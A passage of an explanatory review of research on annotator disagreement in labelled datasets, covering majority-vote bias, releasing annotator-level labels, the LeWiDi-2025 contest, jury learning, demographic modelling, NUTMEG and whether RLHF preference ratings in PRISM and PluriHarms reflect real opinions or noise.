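Pandya and colleagues had an expert review 100 disputed posts from each dataset to separate opinion from error. The expert considered 76% of the disagreements valid in the dataset with 11 types and 69% in the other. The disagreements are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, but the standard was generous, since a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it. In the dataset with 11 types, most of the valid disagreements arose because several labels fitted and annotators could choose only one. For example, two annotators who agree that a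 post is dehumanising and contains a slur can still choose different labels.

In the other dataset, five annotators labeled each post as sexist or not, and they were unanimous on 66% of posts. Using the minority's label instead of the majority's reversed the label of every disputed post, but it raised the share of posts labeled sexist only from 31% to 34%. About 18% of posts must therefore have switched to sexist and about 16% to not sexist, so the minority saw sexism in only slightly more than half of the disputed posts.

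The choice of labels had a larger effect on trained models. The language model RoBERTa marked 28% of posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 49% after training on minority labels. Pandya and colleagues interpret this as the model amplifying a bias in its data. But the model trained on minority labels was also much worse at predicting minority labels than the other was at predicting majority labels, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both misses and false alarms) of 68 out of 100, compared with 84. Part of the increase may have come from the model learning a less consistent rule.

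### The same three annotators for every comment

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, judged whether every comment in that dialect was sexist. They split 2 to 1 on 34% of comments. Carelessness can explain little of this disagreement, since each annotator got at least 95% of the hidden test items right, and they repeated their answer on 93% of the comments they saw twice.

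The same people judged every comment in a dialect, so the published figures can be used to check whether one of them was repeatedly outvoted. The three Moroccan annotators differed most, individually labelling between 33% and 55% of comments sexist. All three chose that label for 28% of comments, so the annotator who used it least applied it to only about another 5%. Since exactly two of the three chose it for a further 21%, that annotator must have been outvoted on at least 16% of all comments. This is at least 46% of the comments on which the three disagreed, compared with 33% if each had been outvoted equally often.

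A majority label hides consistent dissenters like this one. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotator may have a different threshold for sexism rather than a different idea of it, and one person cannot represent a Moroccan minority. The study is also weak evidence of how often people disagree over ordinary comments, because Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos on gender-related topics and oversampled comments that a language model had marked as sexist.

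Bazaid and Zubiaga may have excluded some dissenting views before the labeling began. In a first pilot, anyone living in the right country could take part, and some participants' answers differed markedly from the others'. The researchers then also required annotators to have been born in the country and to hold its nationality. This fits their aim of recording how a community judges its own dialect, but it narrows the range of views.

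Majority labels also affect how developers assess models. The main models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested were wrong on 30% to 45% of disputed comments, compared with 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. When three annotators split 2 to 1 on a comment, the one in the minority also counts as wrong. The errors the researchers examined by hand included 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had "not sexist" as their majority label. On 14 of these, one annotator had chosen "sexist", so a model that did the same agreed with someone who had been outvoted.

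OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist 35 comments that gave religious or modesty advice, while the fine-tuned Arabic models classified them correctly. All three annotators had labeled 23 of these comments not sexist, so annotator disagreement can't explain those errors. Scoring against majority labels counts them the same as errors on comments that divided the annotators, and the two can be separated only by looking at the individual votes.

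### Releasing labels and backgrounds

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset developers release annotator-level labels, preferably in anonymous form, and let users decide whether and how to combine them. They also recommend that developers include annotators' social backgrounds when they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them.

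For their tests, Prabhakaran and colleagues needed each annotator's labels to compare individuals, and the annotators' backgrounds as well to compare social groups. Developers can also use annotator-level labels to train models that predict each person's judgments.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) expands the recommendation on documentation into questions for each stage of a project, from writing the instructions to maintaining the finished dataset. Developers should state, for example, which communities a model trained on the data might affect and whether the annotators include members of those communities. They should also report any analysis of disagreement and explain how the final labels relate to individual answers.

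The list has questions about which perspectives would be harmful to include and how the developers screened them out. In a hypothetical example about toxic tweets, the developers recruit people who have experienced online harassment and reject anyone who fails to mark clearly toxic tweets as toxic. Díaz and colleagues thus accept that developers may exclude some opinions, provided they do so openly. They also warn that relevant experience doesn't always match demographic categories. In one study they cite, people with ties to Chicago communities interpreted tweets about local gang activity very differently from trained graduate students.

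Some of the agreement in these datasets may be false because annotators kept their opinions to themselves, and releasing every vote cannot recover those opinions. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, and they report that workers often try to guess what the person who set the task wants. Munir and colleagues found that insecure workers put compliance ahead of honest judgment to avoid losing money.

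The main objection to releasing annotators' backgrounds is privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of race, gender and age can identify one person in a small pool. Only four of the 104 annotators in DICES are multiracial women. Anyone who knew that a particular multiracial woman had taken part could narrow her answers down to four sets, and might be able to identify hers from her age group. Those answers include her judgments of conversations about race and politics. The risk is highest for the smallest groups, which are also the easiest for a majority to outvote.

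Díaz and colleagues raise the related danger of "predatory inclusion", in which a project recruits marginalised people for their data without enough concern for how others will use it. They ask whether annotators knew what form the published data would take and whether they can withdraw their answers later. The DICES annotators signed consent forms and could decline to answer any question about their background.

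One compromise is to share data only with researchers who request access, as Bazaid and Zubiaga do. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for annotators' demographics, which developers can use to describe the pool as a whole without linking anyone's background to their answers. Developers could also compare groups privately and publish only the results, but then outsiders could not check them. Outsiders can see from the published statistics that 2,387 does not fit with 1,481 annotators, but they would need the individual labels and backgrounds to find out why.

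## The 2025 contest in predicting annotators' disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests compare models that use individual annotators' labels to predict disagreement instead of a single answer. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the third contest, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

### Four datasets and two tasks

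| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 31,984 |
| Irony | Whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 94,342 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Inference | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 | 1,933 |

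The 2023 contest used data on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 datasets are about how people interpret a text, so a minority here means the annotators who interpret it differently from most others, whatever their backgrounds.

Teams could enter two tasks. In the distribution task, they predicted the share of annotators who chose each label. In the individual task, they predicted which label each annotator chose.

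For the two datasets with rating scales, the organisers scored predicted distributions by Wasserstein distance, the average distance votes would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. In the individual task, they averaged the gap between each annotator's predicted and actual rating and divided it by the length of the scale. A perfect score is 0 in both tasks.

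One item in the paraphrase data pairs "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated the pair −1, −3, 5 and 4. Three possible predictions would score as follows:

| Predicted ratings, in the same order | Distribution task | Individual task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 0.325 |
| −2, −2, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 4, 5, −3, −1 | 0 | 0.65 |

The first prediction is close to the mean rating of 1.25 but is off by 2, 4, 4 and 3 points for the four annotators. The second captures both clusters. The third matches the distribution exactly but attributes each side's ratings to the other, an error that only the individual task penalises.

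For irony and inference, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares, and the error rate on individual labels.

None of these measures separates opinions from mistakes. The inference dataset's annotators checked all the labels in a second round to tell errors from valid differences, but the contest used only the first-round labels. A system could therefore improve its score by predicting the annotators' errors.

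### The scores

The organisers set two simple baselines. One guessed at random, and the other gave every item the most frequent label or distribution in the training data. The table compares them with the three teams that ranked highest overall: Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset and task | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
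| Sarcasm, distribution | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Sarcasm, individual | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Irony, distribution | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Irony, individual | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Paraphrase, individual | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Inference, distribution | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
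| Inference, individual | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

The systems beat the baselines by the most on the paraphrase dataset, where the test covered only 50 pairs of questions and four annotators. On irony, the largest dataset, Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of individual annotators' judgments. A baseline that always predicts the most common answer, and so never the rarer one, got 31.6% wrong. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

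Opt-ICL's score of 0.422 on the irony distributions means its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the most-frequent baseline. Some of this error comes from the small number of votes per item. If 30% of all annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five chosen at random would differ from 30% by 17 points on average. Only a system given the identities of the five annotators could do better than that average.

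Even so, a team called PromotionGo used no information about individual annotators and tied with Opt-ICL for first place, at 0.428, in predicting what share of annotators would choose each label in the irony dataset.

### Learning from an annotator's past ratings

The three leading teams all predicted individuals first and then combined those predictions into a distribution. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe how the winning system did this with Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters:

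1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets, many of them with varied human answers.
2. They trained it further on each contest dataset, grouping the ratings by annotator.
3. To predict a judgment, they gave the model as many of that annotator's past ratings as would fit in a prompt of 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), followed by the new item. This came to between 16 and 35 ratings on average, depending on the dataset.
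4. They calculated the probability of each possible label. For the individual task, they submitted the most probable label, or the median on a rating scale. For the distribution task, they averaged the probabilities over the item's annotators, and on two datasets they also mixed in the single-label predictions.

Sorensen and Choi's system depended heavily on in-context learning, in which the model's prompt includes worked examples. When they cut the examples to one per annotator, the error in predicting individual annotators' responses on the paraphrase dataset rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Scores worsened on all four datasets in both tasks, and seven of the eight changes were significant. Removing the annotators' demographic details raised the error rate on irony from 28.9% to 29.5% and made no significant difference on the other datasets.

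The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training and gave it ten past ratings from each annotator (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The language models they tested reproduced annotators' personal habits from such examples. One paraphrase annotator often gave 0 to unrelated questions that the others rated negatively, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that person's ratings. Copying this habit improves the score, but the habit concerns how to use the scale and may not reflect a different opinion about the questions.

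The models also tended to predict unanimity on items that looked straightforward but divided people. In one exchange, someone recalls how much small coins used to buy, and another user replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, although the text contains no obvious cue.

Twinhter trained a much smaller model on text-annotator pairs and did best on the two datasets with four annotators each. Annotators' past behaviour can therefore be useful without a large language model.

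Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest tested only whether a system could predict how those annotators would judge new texts. The predictions would still leave out any group that had no annotators in the pool.

### A separate output for each annotator

An earlier design gave each annotator a separate output in a shared model. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested it on the hate speech and emotion data that Prabhakaran and colleagues had used to study majority labels. The language model BERT turned each post into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator predicted that person's label from those numbers. BERT learned from all annotators' judgments, while each final layer learned only from its own annotator's.

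To compare this design with a standard model trained on majority labels, the researchers took a majority vote of the 18 predicted labels for each hate speech post. The new design predicted the real majority label better, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the standard model. It took 22 minutes to train, and the standard model took 20. Separate models for each annotator took 158 minutes to train and scored 53.5.

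These scores do not show that minority views fared better in the final decision. The design keeps each annotator's view until the model makes its prediction, but an annotator whom the others consistently outvote will still be outvoted at that point. The design does let a developer see the predicted dissent and choose a different decision rule.

The separate outputs also need many judgments from each person. On the emotion data, the design beat the standard model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so their outputs had no positive examples to learn from. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 judgments each, the design did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

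*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by clustering annotators who tend to agree and training one output per cluster. The clustered models predicted labels better than majority-vote models and models of individual annotators, and they required fewer resources than training one model per person. Clustering by agreement can also identify groups who share a minority view without data on their backgrounds, although it can hide a lone dissenter inside a cluster.

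### Choosing whose predicted votes count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's user choose the makeup of a 12-person jury by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit this makeup, predicts each juror's rating of a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, and the comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1.

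The choice of jury can decide whether a comment is called toxic. Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.5 on average and men 0.7. A jury of six women and six men would average 1.1 and call it toxic. With four women and eight men, the average would be 0.97 and the comment would pass.

Gordon and colleagues trained the jury system on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicted one rating per comment for everyone. The standard model represented Black annotators less well than White annotators, with average errors of 1.12 and 0.87. The jury system's errors were 0.65 and 0.60, so much of the difference was predictable from knowing who was judging.

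The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and analysed 16 of the juries. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as many seats as their share in the dataset would imply. Their juries reversed the standard model's decision on about 14% of comments, mostly ones that divided annotators more than usual. However, the comparison is between two different models as well as two different sets of people. A jury in the dataset's original proportions might also have reversed some decisions, so the 14% may overstate the effect of the moderators' choices.

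### Whether demographic groups improve predictions

Jury learning lets users choose jurors by group, but it models each annotator individually. This avoids the ecological fallacy of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If 55% of women and 45% of men find a joke offensive, knowing that an annotator is a woman helps little in predicting her answer. Her reactions to 20 similar jokes would probably help more.

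Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership improves predictions once a model has such individual data. They took 5,002 annotators from the dataset used for jury learning, with about 22 judgments each. To a model with one output per annotator, they added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random, keeping group sizes the same.

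The demographic layers brought no significant improvement. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. Groups may still differ, because the individual outputs may already have captured any group difference. The result is also weak evidence about the smallest groups, since only 23 annotators were non-binary. The study did not test combinations of characteristics, and its comments covered toxicity in general, not attacks on the groups in question.

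In a follow-up study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on five datasets, including the DICES safety ratings. They gave the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education together. These details improved predictions for annotators who had appeared in training, but an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. For new annotators, the demographic details made almost no difference.

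The gains for known annotators came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. The model was using the description to identify individual annotators. The same may have happened in jury learning, where a version with only group information had an average error of 0.81 on annotators who had also appeared in training, compared with 0.90 for the standard model.

Other evidence is more favourable to using demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which annotators' demographic details improved predictions but their ID numbers made them worse. In the 2025 contest, the fourth-placed team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) proposes a model with specialised parts for different groups, with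 two or three parts used at a time depending on the annotator's demographics.

Researchers could also ask annotators about things closer to the judgment itself. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) looks at what people reveal about their hobbies, jobs, attitudes and relationships. A few of an annotator's own judgments may be even more informative. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few of a person's judgments on highly controversial texts were enough to outperform a general model.

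Given these results, a developer who wants to represent minorities would probably do better to collect judgments from members of those groups than to use a model to predict them from a demographic label.

### Separating dissent from carelessness

Models trained on every vote also learn from careless ones. Probabilistic aggregation filters out careless votes but can misclassify a consistent minority as bad annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to avoid both problems by estimating each annotator's reliability while allowing each group its own correct answer.

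Their method assumes that annotator *j*, from group *k*, judges item *i* carefully with probability θ_j and then gives the group's true label, T_ik. Otherwise the annotator picks label *a* with a personal probability ξ_j(a), whatever the item says. The chance of seeing label *a* is therefore

$$P(A_{ij}=a)=\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where the term in bold is 1 if *a* is the group's true label and 0 if not. NUTMEG estimates the reliabilities, the personal habits and each group's labels together, looking for the values that best explain all the answers. If two members of a minority repeatedly disagree with three people from the majority, NUTMEG can conclude that the groups have different answers instead of rating the two as unreliable.

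Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, whose true opinions and error rates they knew. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true label. NUTMEG also recovered the minority's opinions much better when the groups often disagreed.

The method still needs enough minority votes. In another simulation, when a group made up 30% of annotators, five judgments per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. A group making up 10% would need more than 15. If five annotators are chosen at random for each item, 59% of items have no annotator from the 10% group, compared with 17% for the 30% group. Assigning minority annotators to each item would therefore help more than collecting more votes.

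On real data, the researchers trained models on NUTMEG's labels and tested them on the judgments of new annotators. For politeness, these models predicted each group's label distribution better than models trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the unfiltered votes. For offensiveness, the models' performance did not differ significantly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the groups did not differ consistently.

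NUTMEG's main weakness is its assumption that each group has one true label. A woman who consistently disagrees with most other women will look unreliable, even if her judgments are sincere. The method protects a minority only if the chosen groups match how opinions actually divide. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could also group annotators by their past behaviour, but they did not test this.

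### From a predicted split to a decision

Even a perfect prediction of the label distribution does not determine what a system should do. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of users would find a comment toxic. A platform that follows the majority would leave the comment up, while one that removes anything at least a quarter of its users find toxic would take it down. Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for a chatbot's answer, also require a choice about how to act on the prediction.

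Gordon and colleagues argue that a decision-maker also needs to know who disagrees and why. The 40% might include most of the people the comment attacks, or it might be made up of people who missed a joke. Jury learning can show who would probably object, but someone still has to choose the jury. The researchers acknowledge that a user could exclude a relevant group or pick racist jurors, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that affected people can challenge it.

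Unlike real jurors, the predicted jurors also cannot discuss the case or change their minds. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that human moderators review comments predicted to divide annotators sharply, but the moderators would still need a rule for deciding whose objection is enough.

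## Whether disagreement in PRISM and PluriHarms is opinion or noise

Preserving every annotator's vote makes sense only if the votes reflect what annotators actually think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many votes do not, and that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before asking how to combine them.

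Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People who have no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

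A constructed preference still carries some information about what a person cares about, but a non-attitude carries none. If a 6-to-4 split consists of non-attitudes, a method that represents the four dissenters is preserving random noise.

### The two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two public datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to discuss their values or something controversial in some conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated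 model, which gave two answers per turn.

PRISM participants mostly rated different texts, whereas PluriHarms participants all rated the same ones. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. A language model had rewritten thousands of prompts into versions ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle of that range. Like PRISM, PluriHarms was designed to elicit disagreement, so neither dataset shows how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

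### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, using software that measures similarity of meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure counts many reasonable answers as inconsistent. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent but expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in the other four. In one pair, both prompts ask which objects people use to injure themselves, but only one explains that the writer wants to avoid the risks. According to the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were differences of more than 15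 points in the expected direction. Without them, the rate falls to 20%.

The three pairs of equivalent prompts are a better test. People's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. Large differences occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

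However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may not have seen them that way. They gave an average score of 80 to a prompt asking how to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly and 65 to one asking how to maximise its power output, which may sound less dangerous to someone who is not an engineer.

In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts or the answers were not identical, so the person may have been responding to a change in the text.

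Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference, but the larger set may include different models' answers to the same message, since Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 such comparisons in PRISM's opening turns. Annotators who scored those answers differently would be expressing a preference rather than being inconsistent.

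### Forty-four repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had rated exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers read each case and sorted it into one of four categories:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Unsettled opinion |
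|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. Another scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, which they classified as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A measurement artifact is a score that suggests a misreading, such as 47 for an answer that only repeated the question.

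These cases cannot show how common unstable ratings are, because the researchers selected them for being unstable. The cases also provide little evidence about moral or political opinions, since only four of the 44 involve values and all 25 non-attitudes concern greetings, thanks or facts. The pattern in the table is partly a result of the method, because the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about the content. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

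Kirk and colleagues had already looked at repeated ratings in PRISM without selecting for inconsistency. In 44 cases, one person happened to rate identical answers to the same prompt, and the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. When different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average.

This comparison suggests that most of the disagreement between people is not random error, but it does not test whether opinions last. The identical answers usually came from two versions of the same model and appeared together, so it was easy to give them the same score. Much of the material was also trivial. Eight people's scores for one standard reply to "hello" ranged from 21 to 100, probably more because they used the slider differently than because their values differed.

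Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats may not have been separate occasions either. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. Four of the nine PRISM cases printed in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. Because the slider hides its number, this would be a surprising coincidence unless the slider started in the middle and some people did not move it.

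### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

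$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and PluriHarms includes such differences by design. The ratio therefore rises when someone sensibly rates a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90, while someone who rates everything about self-harm 80 looks perfectly consistent.

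To measure the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% may combine the two comparisons, since 17 and 11 together make 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half changes about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one in five.

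The paper's abstract also says that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. Since the halves are about equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The difference between the halves is also a reason not to filter this way. If the less consistent annotators are more tolerant of borderline prompts, removing them removes a point of view along with any noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude one social group in particular, but it could still remove a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering or down-weighting such annotators would produce better reward models.

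PluriHarms also contains evidence that people differ in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 of the prompts and had it predict each annotator's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 25.4 points when it was given the annotators' average ratings, but 19.6 when it was given the individual's own. If individuals' ratings differed from the average only because of noise, they could not have improved the predictions. However, some of the gain may come from habits such as rating everything high, which the model could detect without any information about the person's values.

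Demographic and psychological traits explained much less of the variance in ratings, at 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. The stable differences in PluriHarms are therefore mostly between individuals rather than between the social groups the researchers measured.

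### Asking the same people twice

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that ordinary comparison data cannot separate opinion from noise. They assume that each person has a stable tendency to choose answer A over answer B. This tendency, *m*, is the person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, so it ranges from −1 for someone who always chooses B to 1 for someone who always chooses A. The net preference, μ, is the average of *m* across everyone, and the persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of *m* between people.

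People with no preference can also be forced to choose. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they then pick A or B with equal probability. The share of A votes in anonymous data is (1 + μ)/2, so any amount of such data reveals only the net preference. A 50-50 split always gives μ = 0, whatever lies behind it:

| What lies behind a 50-50 split | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees with themselves | Persistent disagreement, τ | No preference |
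|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Half choose A about 95% of the time, half about 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 0% |
| Half choose A 60% of the time, half 40% | 50% | 48% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Everyone wavers equally | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Asking the same people twice separates most of these cases. A person with tendency *m* gives two different answers with probability (1 − *m*²)/2. Two people chosen at random give different answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over everyone and subtracting it from the second gives

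$$D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice disagrees with himself 10% of the time, the gap is 0.4 and persistent disagreement is 0.8. If he disagrees with himself 50% of the time, the gap and persistent disagreement are both zero, and the split contains no stable opinions to represent.

Repeats cannot separate the last two rows, in which τ is zero, unless annotators can also decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together recover the net preference, persistent disagreement and the share of people without a preference. They suggest averaging out the disagreement if it is mostly noise, personalising if it is persistent, and asking for more information if many people have no preference.

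The researchers tested their methods only on synthetic data, but the formula can be applied to the Arabic sexism labels that Bazaid and Zubiaga collected. Their three annotators split 2 to 1 on 34% of comments. Two of the three possible pairs disagree in each split, so a random pair of annotators would disagree on about 23% of comments. Annotators changed their own answers on 7% of the comments they saw twice. If the repeated comments were typical, about 16 of the 23 percentage points, more than two-thirds of the disagreement, were persistent.

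The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from their stable tendency. Someone who repeats a remembered answer will look more certain than they are, and someone who has since changed their mind will look unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats, or asking the repeats in another session. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. However, measuring persistent disagreement to within about 0.1 on one question could take about 400 repeated pairs, so most projects would have to estimate it across many questions.

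Persistent answers may also reflect a consistent reading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer the same way every time without disagreeing about which response is more informative. Repeating the questions still avoids NUTMEG's assumption that each group has one true label.

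### Unstable people in stable groups

Groups can differ even when persistent disagreement is low. In the third row of the table, people change their own answers 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Yet one half of them chooses A 60% of the time and the other half 40%. If these halves are social groups, a survey of 1,000 people from each would easily detect the 20-point difference. A system that followed only the first group would serve the second worse, even though hardly anyone in either group has a firm opinion.

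PRISM contains some signs of group differences like this. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of participants choose a language model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off, which the overall average does not show. The researchers caution that the samples are small and that groups may have asked about different things, so the result might not reflect different opinions of the same answers.

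Pooled comparisons can hide such groups. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, another 2026 paper, argues that no amount of pooled comparison data can reveal both how large conflicting subgroups are and what each one prefers. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour A over B. This could happen if 60% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B, or if 80% each choose A three-quarters of the time and the other 20% always choose B. The minority is twice as large in the first case.

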